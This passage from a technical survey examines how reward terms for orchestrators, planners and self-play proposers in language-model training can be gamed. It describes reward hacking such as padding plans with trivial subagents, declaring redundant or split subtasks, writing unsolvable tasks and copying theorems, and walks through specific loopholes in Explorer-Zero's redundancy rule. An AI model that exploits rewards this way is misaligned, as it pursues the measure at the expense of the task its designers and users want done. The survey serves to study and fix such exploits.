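| Unbalanced: subtasks of 31, 3, 3 and 3 companies | 4 | 0.80 | 33 | 42 |
| Padded: the balanced plan plus six trivial subtasks at the same time | 10 | 0.92 | 12 | 48 |
| Empty: ten trivial subtasks, then the orchestrator works alone | 10 | 1.00 | 43 | 52 |

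During training, Moonshot limits critical steps instead of total steps. With a limit of 30, only the balanced and padded plans can finish the task. The limit therefore discourages serial collapse even without a bonus, since an orchestrator that works alone runs out of steps. Moonshot strengthened this effect by writing training tasks that are too long for one agent, such as searches across many independent sources. The task instructions don't tell the model to delegate.

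The limit also works against the empty plan, which has the highest finish rate but takes longer than working alone. The padded plan is harder to prevent. *Kimi K2.5* correctly says that extra subtasks help under this measure only if they shorten the critical path, but they also don't hurt if they run alongside longer ones. The padded plan's six trivial subagents finish while the others are still working, so they add nothing to the critical steps, and the two bonuses reward them.

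Suppose, for illustration, that both weights are 0.2 and the instantiation reward is 0.1 per subagent, up to a maximum of 1. The task succeeds only if the subagents complete all four real subtasks, which has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The balanced plan then earns 0.41 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.65, and the padded plan earns 0.79. The empty plan fails because it exceeds the limit, but it still earns 0.40 from the bonuses.

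If the subagents complete real subtasks with probability 0.6, the balanced plan earns only 0.33, which is less than the empty plan earns, just as the weak household robot earned more by abandoning its task. Moonshot trains the orchestrator with small subagents first, to save computation, and switches to larger ones later. Since the weights are also highest early in training, trivial delegation is probably most rewarding then.

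### What annealing removes

Once both weights reach zero, the balanced plan earns 0.41 and the empty plan earns nothing. Training on the task reward should then move the orchestrator away from empty delegation, provided it still tries real delegation often enough to learn that it earns more.

The padded plan also earns 0.41, so annealing removes the incentive to pad but doesn't penalize padding. An orchestrator that learned to pad while the bonuses were high could keep doing it, just as the trailer-editing agent kept making extra tool calls after its step reward had faded. In practice, padding may still hurt the final answer indirectly, because the orchestrator has to read six more reports, which take up space in its context.

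A penalty on total steps would discourage padding directly, since the padded plan takes 48 steps and the balanced one 42. But working alone takes only 41, so a large enough penalty would bring back serial collapse. Delegation nearly always takes more total work, even when it saves time.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* includes such a penalty. It trains a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator with a reward of four terms, each worth up to 1, for a correct answer, the right format, variety and efficiency. Half of the variety term rewards making enough parallel calls per round on average, with no extra reward for calls beyond that threshold. The other half rewards using enough different tools. The efficiency term shrinks once an attempt exceeds its budgets for text and tool use, and it reaches zero at twice the budgets.

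The threshold and the budgets both discourage padding, but the three extra terms don't depend on a correct answer. A wrong answer within the budget can earn as much (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3) as a correct answer that took twice the budget (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3). An orchestrator could therefore give up on hard problems early without losing any reward.

### A small bonus for correct answers only

In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tie the bonus for parallel work to the answer. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to divide its reasoning about mathematics problems into threads that run at the same time. The model writes a short outline for each thread. Each thread runs without access to the others, and once all have finished, the model continues from the combined text. The model chooses its own subtasks and receives a bonus for working in parallel, although the threads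 aren't subagents with their own tools.

A correct answer earns 1, plus

bonus = min(0.5 × η, 0.2), where η = 1 − longest path / total tokens

The longest path is the number of tokens the model must write one after another. A wrong answer gets no reward, no matter how much of the work ran in parallel.

The model could inflate η by adding redundant threads. Suppose a solution has 10,000 tokens and a longest path of 8,000. Then η is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.1. If the model adds two pointless threads of 2,000 tokens alongside the existing ones, the total rises to 14,000 and the longest path stays the same. This raises η to 0.43 and the bonus to its maximum of 0.2, although the answer arrives no sooner.

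Lian and colleagues considered this possibility and found no clear evidence of it. They give three explanations:

- The model first learned from examples in which the threads divided the problem sensibly.
- Each attempt has a limit of 40,000 tokens across all threads, which rules out very large numbers of them.
- The bonus is small and capped, so the reward depends mainly on getting the right answer.

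They also considered penalizing the length of the longest path itself, which redundant threads could not reduce. They decided against this because the penalty is hard to scale and could discourage long reasoning when a problem needs it. The trained model answered 71.9% of questions correctly across six sets of problems, compared with 72.2% for a model that reasons in a single sequence. The trained model's longest path averaged 13,200 tokens, compared with 15,100 for the single-sequence model.

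One of their comparisons suggests that the same bonus can still cause problems. GRPO normally subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards vary. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and half get a bonus of 0.10 and half 0.12. Each reward differs from the average by only 0.01, but the standard deviation is also 0.01, so the division produces scores of −1 and +1. A group with four right and four wrong answers and no bonuses gets the same scores, so a 0.02 difference in the bonus counts as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

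Lian and colleagues trained the model both ways. The table shows results on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Total tokens | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| With division by the standard deviation | 74.8% | 30,100 | 18,700 |
| Without it | 79.9% | 21,100 | 16,900 |

They conclude that the division causes the model to pursue parallelism at the expense of correct answers. These averages give an η of about 0.38 with the division and 0.20 without it. The bonus stops growing at 0.4, so the model trained with the division came close to the maximum. Yet its longest path was longer, so despite its higher measured acceleration it was slower as well as less accurate. It raised the measured acceleration by writing 9,000 more tokens. Redundant threads would have this effect, but the averages alone can't show whether the extra text was redundant.

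A low weight is therefore not enough to keep a bonus small if the training method rescales rewards afterwards. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* also divides by the standard deviation. But it leaves out questions that a larger model always or never answered correctly, which should mean fewer groups in which only the bonuses differ.

### The missing run without the subagent

Capping or fading a bonus limits the damage from trivial subtasks. It would be more direct to reward the orchestrator only for subagents that improved the result, but an ordinary training run doesn't show which ones did.

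Suppose an orchestrator always starts a subagent to check its sources, and 70% of its answers are correct. Without the subagent, the share might drop to 50%, which would make the subagent very useful, or stay at 70%, which would make it a waste. The training records would look the same in both cases, because they contain no attempts without the subagent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* calls this the non-identifiability of decisions to create subagents.

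Some variety between attempts helps only a little. Two attempts at the same question may differ in the number of subagents, the wording of the subtasks and what the searches happened to find. If the attempt with six subagents succeeds and the one with five fails, any of these differences could be the cause.

### Comparing decompositions with nested rollouts

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) separates two decisions that usually share one reward. Its orchestrator first divides a task into subtasks, then decides how to organize the work on each, for example by giving it to a single worker, having several workers debate it, or adding a reviewer. A separate component selects the workers.

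A good division can fail because of poor organization. Ordinary training usually tries each division only once, so it can't tell the two causes apart. Wu and Lu try several divisions of the same task, and for each division they try several ways of organizing the work. These are *nested rollouts*. The two decisions then get separate scores:

score of a division = its average result − average result of all divisions

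score of an organization = its reward − average reward for the same division

For example, suppose the orchestrator tries divisions A and B three times each, and A succeeds twice and B once. Their average results are 0.67 and 0.33, and the overall average is 0.5, so A scores +0.17 and B scores −0.17. A's one failure affects the division's score only through its average. Ignoring costs, the organization that succeeded under B scores +0.67, because its result of 1 is that far above B's average.

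The reward for organizing the work also depends on the number of worker calls:

reward = quality × e^(−β × calls)

With a β of 0.05, for example, a success earns 0.82 if it took 4 calls and 0.61 if it took 10. A failure earns 0 however few calls it took, so the orchestrator can't gain by saving calls if it then fails the task.

Wu and Lu trained an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator to direct six other models with 4 to 14 billion parameters each. The table shows average scores on eight sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and planning, as Wu and Lu added each part of the method. All versions used the same number of training attempts.

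| Orchestrator | Average score | Worker calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Both decisions at once, one shared reward | 48.5 | 6.29 |
| Two separate decisions | 49.2 | 7.33 |
| With information on how well the workers suit each subtask | 49.6 | 7.52 |
| With nested comparisons | 51.9 | 7.78 |
| With the charge for worker calls | 51.5 | 5.35 |

The nested comparisons produced the largest improvement, 2.3 points. The penalty then cut worker calls by almost a third but lowered the score by 0.4 points. The best worker on its own scored 39.2.

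This reward has no bonus for finishing subtasks, so trivial ones earn nothing. But Wu and Lu apply the penalty for calls only to how the work is organized, because they argue that neither fine nor coarse divisions are better in general. The part of the training that controls the number of subtasks therefore doesn't directly reward keeping it low.

Their results suggest it stayed low anyway. In one test, they kept the trained orchestrator's divisions but gave each subtask to only one worker. This took only 1.68 calls per task on average, so the average task had fewer than two subtasks, and the orchestrator often didn't divide the task at all. The score was 50.4, 1.1 points below the full system. The full system therefore used most of its calls to have several workers handle the same subtask, for a fairly small gain.

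Nested rollouts compare one way of dividing a task only with the other ways the orchestrator tried. They show whether delegation itself helps only if the orchestrator makes some attempts without dividing the task. They also require many complete attempts at each task, which would take a lot of compute for a system that makes 1,500 tool calls per attempt.

### Rewarding the gain from a plan

In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a planner to write plans for an executor, which carries out tasks in text-based simulations and is not itself trained. The simplest reward for the planner would be how much of the task the executor completes with the plan. But a capable executor may succeed despite a bad plan, and the planner would still get the credit.

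They instead reward the planner for the difference that the plan makes:

1. The executor attempts the task without a plan, which takes *n* steps.
2. It attempts the task again with the plan, which takes *m* steps.
3. If it completes more of the task with the plan, the planner earns (1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. Otherwise it earns 0.
4. A stronger version of the same executor does the same, and the two rewards are added together.

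The main experiments set α to 0.2. If an executor fails after 20 steps without the plan and succeeds in 15 with it, the planner earns 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. A plan made up of trivial subtasks normally wouldn't change the executor's performance, so it would earn nothing. The planner also earns a fixed amount for using the right format.

The next table shows average scores on the household tasks in ALFWorld, with GPT-4.1 as the executor. The planner had not trained with this executor.

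| Plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.5 |
| From GPT-4.1 itself | 79.5 |
| From the planner before reinforcement learning | 79.6 |
| From a planner rewarded for completion | 81.5 |
| From a planner rewarded for the gain | 84.0 |

The gain reward scored 2.5 points higher than the completion reward. Unlike the completion reward, it compares the result with a run without the plan, uses two executors and favours short solutions. Without the factor for short solutions, the score was 83.2, so that factor may account for about a third of the advantage. Setting α to 1, which favours short solutions more strongly, slightly reduced the number of steps the executor needed but lowered its score to 82.9.

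Si and colleagues use GRPO, which already compares several plans for the same task, so subtracting the same baseline from each plan's result would leave their ranking unchanged. The gain reward has a different effect because it is zero whenever an executor can complete the task unaided. The planner therefore learns mostly from tasks on which an executor needs help. But a plan that causes a capable executor to fail also earns zero, the same as a harmless plan. Si and colleagues removed harmful plans from the examples used to train the planner before reinforcement learning, but this part of the reward doesn't penalize new ones.

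Chance is a larger problem. Suppose a plan is useless, and the executor completes a task 60% of the time with or without it. The executor will still succeed with the plan and fail without it in 24% of paired attempts (0.6 × 0.4), and the planner will be rewarded each time. More attempts would reduce this error but require more compute.

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary by chance. They compared agents with and without subagents on 30 randomly chosen tasks from ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The share of hidden tests passed differed by an average of about 7 percentage points between two attempts with the same setup, more than the average benefit of subagents. When they repeated the whole comparison, subagents went from helping to hurting, or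 the reverse, on 10 of the 30 tasks.

Crediting individual subagents would be harder still. With six subagents, leaving out each one in turn takes six more attempts, and testing every combination takes 64 in total, not counting repeats to average out chance.

### Delegation in deployed coding agents

Finished products also delegate work that keeps many subagents busy without advancing the task. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code) on 354 tasks, with and without subagents.

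In one ProgramBench task, Kimi Code had to rebuild a tool that highlights log files. It started 17 subagents to investigate the tool's behaviour but assigned none of them to write the program. The main agent waited for their reports, began to plan the implementation, and ran out of time. The result passed 0 of 785 tests. The subagents' finish rate would not have revealed the problem, since they could all complete their investigations without anyone writing code.

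This case illustrates the weakness of a finish rate but is not evidence that rewarding it caused the failure. Kimi Code used Kimi K3, a later model than K2.5, and the researchers studied the products' behaviour, not their training. Kimi Code also did very badly on these tasks without subagents, passing 1.5% of ProgramBench tests alone and 1.7% with subagents.

Another of their cases shows why the slowest subagent matters. Kimi Code had to rebuild a tool for processing biological sequences, and it gave the tool's commands to 20 subagents at once. The main agent waited for all of them to finish. It had assumed they could run for two hours, but the whole task was limited to 40 minutes, and 18 subagents were still working at the deadline. The main agent never combined or tested the results, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

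Li and colleagues identified 804 coordination failures in 650 of the 1,062 attempts that allowed subagents. In 154 of these failures, the main agent started so many subagents that they used up the time or resources needed for critical work. In 40, subagents investigated in parallel while the implementation waited. Attempts that allowed subagents took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark, and used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens. Moonshot's reported speed-up came from searches whose parts are largely independent, whereas the parts of a program have to fit together.

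Lyu and colleagues show that even a fair comparison with and without subagents can credit delegation for gains that have another cause. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.8 percentage points and nearly quadrupled the cost. When the researchers instead added one sentence to a single agent's instructions, telling it to explore the original program's behaviour before writing its own, its score rose by 6.7 points for about 50% more money. Most of the apparent benefit of delegation could therefore have come from more thorough checking, which doesn't require subagents. With a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, subagents added only 2.8 points. A reward based on the gain from delegation would have the same problem. If the single agent used for comparison stops too early, the orchestrator is rewarded for any extra checking,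 whether or not it divided the task well.

More checking doesn't always help either. In one experiment, a single agent had to improve its copy of a program that displays differences between files. After resuming an earlier session, it spent the first hour checking only the colouring of code, the one unfinished item in its notes. Six hours later, it still passed the same tests. Agents that started from the same code with an empty conversation tested a wider range of features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. The agent had been instructed to keep comparing its program with the original until time ran out, so an agent can settle into unproductive subtasks even without a bonus for completing them.

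## Proposers that write tasks and subtasks for a solver

In self-play, a proposer invents whole tasks and a solver trains on them. The proposer usually gets more reward when the solver struggles, which reverses the incentive to choose easy subtasks. A proposer can exploit this too, by writing impossible, ambiguous or needlessly complicated tasks.

### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling one simulated agent. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In one version of the game, Bob has to undo what Alice did. In the other, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. The rewards are

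Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take, and γ is only a scaling factor here. If Bob fails, t_B is all the time that Alice left.

Suppose the limit is 30 steps and γ is 1. Alice earns 0 for a trivial task that takes her one step to do and Bob one step to undo. If she spends 3 steps on something Bob can't undo, t_B is 27 and she earns 24. If she spends 10 steps on a task that Bob also fails, t_B is 20 and she earns 10. Alice therefore does best with the simplest task that Bob can't yet do, and has to find another once Bob has learned it.

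Alice also has to carry out the task to propose it. In the version with a reset, Bob can always succeed by repeating Alice's steps if the environment responds the same way each time. In the undo version, Bob's task may be impossible. Alice could break a vase in one step and earn 28, so this version only suits environments where the agent can reverse nearly everything.

In one training run in a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice's tasks at first involved no objects, then one, and later two or three. When Alice acted at random, the tasks never involved more than one object. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes two later additions: a penalty for undesirable goals, and training Bob to imitate Alice's route so that Bob learns even from failures.

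### From practice tasks to a manager

*Learning Goal Embeddings via Self-Play for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Sukhbaatar, Denton and colleagues, 2018) used the game to train the lower level of a hierarchy. In a grid world, Alice takes 5 steps, and Bob has 7 steps to reach the state she reached. Bob earns 1 if he succeeds, and Alice earns 1 if he fails. A third policy, Charlie, then replaces Alice and becomes the manager, giving Bob a new subgoal every 5 steps.

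Charlie plans the real task and learns only from the reward for that task. It earns nothing for subtasks, as is true of the planner in most classical hierarchies. The policy that was rewarded for hard subtasks never plans the real task.

They also tested this on a version of Ant Gather, one of the tasks used for HIRO, where the ant averaged 0.5 with the manager. Three methods without a manager, including the original self-play, never reached a positive average.

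### A fixed reward for every subtask

*Explorer-Zero* applies self-play to language models and rewards the proposer for subtasks as well as difficulty. The proposer starts in a simulated environment with no task, explores, names a candidate task and carries it out. It can declare subtasks along the way, and each declaration saves the current state as a checkpoint. The solver later starts from the same initial state and sees only the description of the final task.

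A valid proposal earns

proposer's reward = (1 − |2p − 1|) + 0.3 × K + 0.3 × A

Here p is the share of eight solver attempts that complete the final task, and K is the number of non-redundant subtasks. A is the number of different kinds of action the proposer used (applications in AppWorld, verbs in the text-based simulations). An invalid proposal earns 0.

The difficulty term is 1 when half the attempts succeed, 0.5 when a quarter or three-quarters do, and 0 when all or none do. Because the terms are added, subtasks can compensate for a task that teaches nothing. Excluding A, a task that the solver always completes earns 1.5 if it has five subtasks, while a task of ideal difficulty with one subtask earns 1.3.

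Two rules limit this. The proposer must reach every checkpoint itself within 30 or 40 turns, depending on the environment, so it can't declare impossible subtasks or an unlimited number of easy ones. It also gets no credit for redundant subtasks. Two subtasks are redundant if they both record identical changes since the start and have descriptions with a word overlap above 0.6. The overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two descriptions.

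### Whether the proposer padded

On AppWorld, the average number of declared subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training. To check whether the subtasks were useful, Liu and colleagues traced the final changes back through the proposer's code to every step that had produced them or supplied data for them.

This proposer used a larger share of its steps for the final task and made fewer requests to the applications than one trained without subtasks, in runs of about the same length. In a separate analysis, the number of subtask boundaries across which the proposer carried information rose from 0.57 to 1.13 per proposal. That analysis also found a much smaller rise in declared subtasks, from 0.89 to 1.19, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

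This is good evidence against large-scale padding, but the proposer also wrote the final task, so it can make a pointless change count as a contribution by including it in the task description. In one published example, the proposer empties a user's shopping cart and then creates a reminder to review expensive purchases. Every step serves the task as written, whether or not anyone would ask for it.

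Another example comes close to padding. Late in training, the proposer wrote a task to create a playlist and add four songs. It declared three subtasks: logging in, looking through the user's music, and creating the playlist with suitable songs. The proposer's instructions forbid declaring a login as a subtask, but the filter didn't reject this one. The proposer also declared the last subtask before adding any songs, so the saved checkpoint contained an empty playlist.

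Checkpoints like these can mislead the solver. The solver earns a reward of 1 if it completes the task. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtasks it finished. Under this formula, a solver that logged in, retrieved the same music and created the empty playlist would earn 1 without adding a song. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt can earn as much as a success, but they don't report how often this happened.

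The proposer trained for only 60 steps on AppWorld, which may be too few to discover the best exploits. It also didn't maximize the reward for variety, since the share of tasks that used several applications fell from 27% to 18%.

### Loopholes in the redundancy rule

The redundancy rule is easy to evade because it applies only when both conditions hold. "Cool a plate" and "Cool the plate" share two of four distinct words, an overlap of 0.5, so a proposer could declare the same cooled plate twice and earn 0.6 instead of 0.3. Comparing only the states would prevent this, but subtasks that look something up often leave the state unchanged, so the rule would also have to compare what the agent found.

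Splitting is even simpler. Each song added to a playlist creates a different state, so four songs can become four subtasks worth 1.2 in total. The rule includes no test for whether one subtask would have been enough.

The proposer could also make a real but pointless change, such as moving a spoon to a drawer. The solver has to match the final state, so if the spoon is still in the drawer at the end and the description doesn't mention it, the solver will probably fail and the difficulty term will drop. But the proposer could declare the subtask and then put the spoon back, which would earn the extra 0.3 without affecting the final task.

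The reward rules allow these exploits, but the login subtask is the only evidence that the proposer used any of them. Multiplying the subtask bonus by the difficulty term would at least remove the bonus in tasks that the solver always or never completes. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) also multiplies its reward terms. Its proposer writes optimization problems, and an invalid problem earns nothing, however elaborate its structure.

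### What the subtasks added

The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed. The first two columns are for a model with 4 billion parameters and the last is for one with 30 billion.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
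| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

R-Zero trains its proposer and treats the solver's most common result as correct. Self-Challenging uses an untrained proposer that writes a test program for each task. Explorer-Zero did better than both and nearly matched training on human-written tasks in AppWorld.

Without subtasks, success fell by 18.6 points on ALFWorld, 18.2 on ScienceWorld and 13.8 on AppWorld. This comparison removes both the proposer's reward for declaring subtasks and the solver's partial credit, so the whole gain could have come from the partial credit. An experiment could test this by keeping the partial credit and the instruction to declare subtasks, but no longer rewarding the proposer for declaring them.

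### Tasks that are hard for the wrong reason

Suppose a proposer asks the solver to predict the output of a program that prints "heads" or "tails" at random. The solver will be right half the time however long it trains. A reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate gives this useless task the highest possible score.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, warn that rewarding medium difficulty alone often leads proposers to write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. They use the same difficulty formula as Explorer-Zero but multiply it by 1 for a valid task and 0 for an invalid one. For tasks that require calling software tools, this quality gate has three conditions:

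- The task has the required format.
- Its hidden answer key passes the programmed checks for that kind of task.
- The most common answer among ten solver attempts matches the proposer's answer, with no tie.

The last condition tests agreement rather than correctness. If the solver guesses between two equally plausible answers, the proposer's answer will win more than half of ten votes about 38% of the time. The proposer and solver also start as copies of the same model, so they may make the same mistakes. The gate also rejects a sound task if most of the solver's attempts give the same wrong answer. Logic puzzles avoid these problems because a program can check the solution.

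The system also has a library of *skills*, packages of rules, examples and checks that guide the proposer. Self-play with skills raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on tool-use tests from 60.2 to 66.7, compared with 64.1 without skills. But Huang and colleagues didn't test the system without the gate. The accepted tasks also showed no drift towards excessive difficulty. Without skills, the tasks were too easy, since the solver completed about 70% of attempts and the reward's target was 50%.

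### Testing the gate

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested a gate on the solver's training data. The proposer writes short Python programs and earns 1 minus the solver's accuracy at predicting the output, so a program whose output nobody can predict earns the maximum. The gate admits a program only if it runs and produces the same output twice.

They rewarded some solvers for correct predictions and others for agreement among their own 16 answers. They repeated the experiment in a toy language whose programs always produce one definite integer. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the toy language. The table shows accuracy after training.

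| Solver rewarded for | Python, with gate | Python, no gate | Toy language, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71% | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | 67% | under 1% | 18–38% |

Without the gate, the Python training data filled up with programs whose output depended on details such as random ordering or how decimals were displayed. Rewarding correct answers couldn't help, because many programs had no single correct answer. In the toy language, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting level, while those rewarded for agreement still collapsed, having learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong.

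When Pu and colleagues admitted 5% of the programs that the gate would have rejected, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy fell clearly only when they admitted a much larger share, so a designer who watched only the test results would have missed the early warning.

### Artificially complex theorems

A gate can confirm that a task is well posed but not that it is worth learning. Lean, for example, can verify the proof of a convoluted theorem as easily as the proof of a useful one.

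*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) represents theorems as points in a network. Two theorems are linked if any prover has a similar chance of proving both. The proposer starts from a known theorem, moves to a random neighbour and keeps it if the current prover has a reasonable chance of proving it. The prover then trains on the new theorems, and the process repeats.

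They prove that the number of provable theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected. More precisely, for any finite set of theorems, at least a fraction 1/κ of the links from those theorems must lead outside the set. The guaranteed minimum then grows in each round by a factor of

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

where ε is the share of training theorems that the prover may fail to learn. If κ is 2 and ε is 0.05, the factor is about 1.18, or 18% growth per round.

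The number of theorems a prover knows is a poor measure of progress, though, because a prover could learn endless variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of one the prover knows. If two provers each know six theorems, this count may be higher for the one whose theorems span two clusters instead of one. Chen and Li's proposer follows a fixed rule and earns no reward, so the growth result doesn't show that a rewarded proposer would explore in this way.

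In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how a rewarded proposer behaves. They gave it 3,323 theorems and asked it to write an easier, related theorem for each one the solver hadn't proved. Its reward is a difficulty score multiplied by a quality score. The difficulty score is 0 if the solver fails all eight attempts or if the new theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the solve rate. A third copy of the model, the Guide, gives the quality score based on whether the new theorem is relevant and clearly stated.

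Without the Guide, more than 80% of the new theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", and the conclusions grew much longer. These theorems were hard enough to earn reward but did little to help the solver prove the original ones. With the Guide, the share of such conclusions stayed close to that in the original set. Bailey and colleagues estimate that with unlimited training their system would solve 7% more of the theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. After 200 rounds, their 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter model could with four attempts at each.

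The researchers based the Guide's instructions on a long trial run, in which they read the generated theorems, noted flaws and told the Guide to score theorems with those flaws lower. The Guide is therefore good at catching exploits they had already seen. A proposer in another field, or in a longer run, may find new ones.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

Two tasks with the same solve rate can teach a solver very different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer for tasks that would change the solver in a useful direction. It compares two gradients, which describe how training would adjust the solver's parameters. One gradient, g, comes from a correct solution to the proposed task. The other, g_ref, comes from reference problems that represent what the designer wants the solver to learn. For a small training step of size η,

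improvement on the reference problems ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

The product also grows when g is larger, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which depends only on their directions. A task is eligible only if the solver completes it in some but not all attempts.

In one experiment, the proposer wrote programming tasks while the reference set contained 32 mathematics problems. The table compares average accuracy on three programming tests and five mathematics tests.

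| Proposer's reward | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver's reward) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Direction | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The difficulty reward didn't improve mathematics scores over a single run with no proposer reward. The gain from rewarding direction varied between its three runs, and calculating the gradients takes extra time. When each method had about 69 hours of processor time, the direction reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.0 point in programming and 0.7 in mathematics.

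The new reward produced its own exploit in theorem proving. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved, and its proof supplies the reference gradient, so the easiest way to match the gradient is to copy the theorem. In an audit after 39 rounds, 77.5% of the eligible proposals were the same theorem with different names, compared with 0.3% under the difficulty reward. By round 75, the share of near-copies had reached 96%.

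The fix is to multiply the reward by 1 minus the word overlap with the original theorem. This reduced pure renamings to 1%. With this change, the system took 93 rounds to prove as many theorems as it had in 150 rounds with the difficulty reward, and it used 40% less processor time. By round 150 the totals were nearly equal, at 2,031 theorems with the change and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. These results come from one run per method. In the programming experiment, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it could not copy them.

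*G-Zero* (2026) guards against a similar shortcut. Its proposer writes a question with a hint and gets more reward if the hint strongly changes another model's response. A long, rambling hint could do this without being useful, so the system penalizes hints over 200 characters, subtracting 0.09 from the reward for a 500-character hint.

### When someone else sets the task

A planner working on a user's task should make the work easier. Suppose the task needs three subtasks, and the planner can choose versions that the worker completes 90% of the time or versions it completes 50% of the time. The whole task succeeds 73% of the time with the easier subtasks and 12.5% with the harder ones. Explorer-Zero's difficulty term would give each easier subtask 0.2 and each harder one 1. A planner should not receive this reward, because the worker's failures leave the user's task unfinished and no longer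 serve as practice.

The rule that a proposer must reach every checkpoint itself is useful in training but not when planning a new task, because a planner that had reached every checkpoint would already have done the work. The rule also requires that the system can reset the environment and save its states, which Liu and colleagues note is not possible on live websites.

Quality gates transfer to planners more easily, because a vague or contradictory subtask is as harmful in a user's task as in a training exercise and should earn the planner no reward. Penalties for copying are also relevant, since a planner can restate the whole task as a single subtask.

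The Guide is the closest match to a planner's situation, because it scores new theorems by their relevance to a theorem that someone else supplied. But relevance is a weaker requirement than the one for lemmas, which must together imply the theorem.

CompassPlay's reward measures how much a solver would learn from a task. If the worker is fixed, the planner's reward would need to measure how much its subtasks improve the result, for example by comparing the same executor with and without a plan, as Si and colleagues do. If the worker still needs practice, the designer can first reward difficult subtasks in a separate training phase, as with Alice and Bob, and then give the planner only the task reward.
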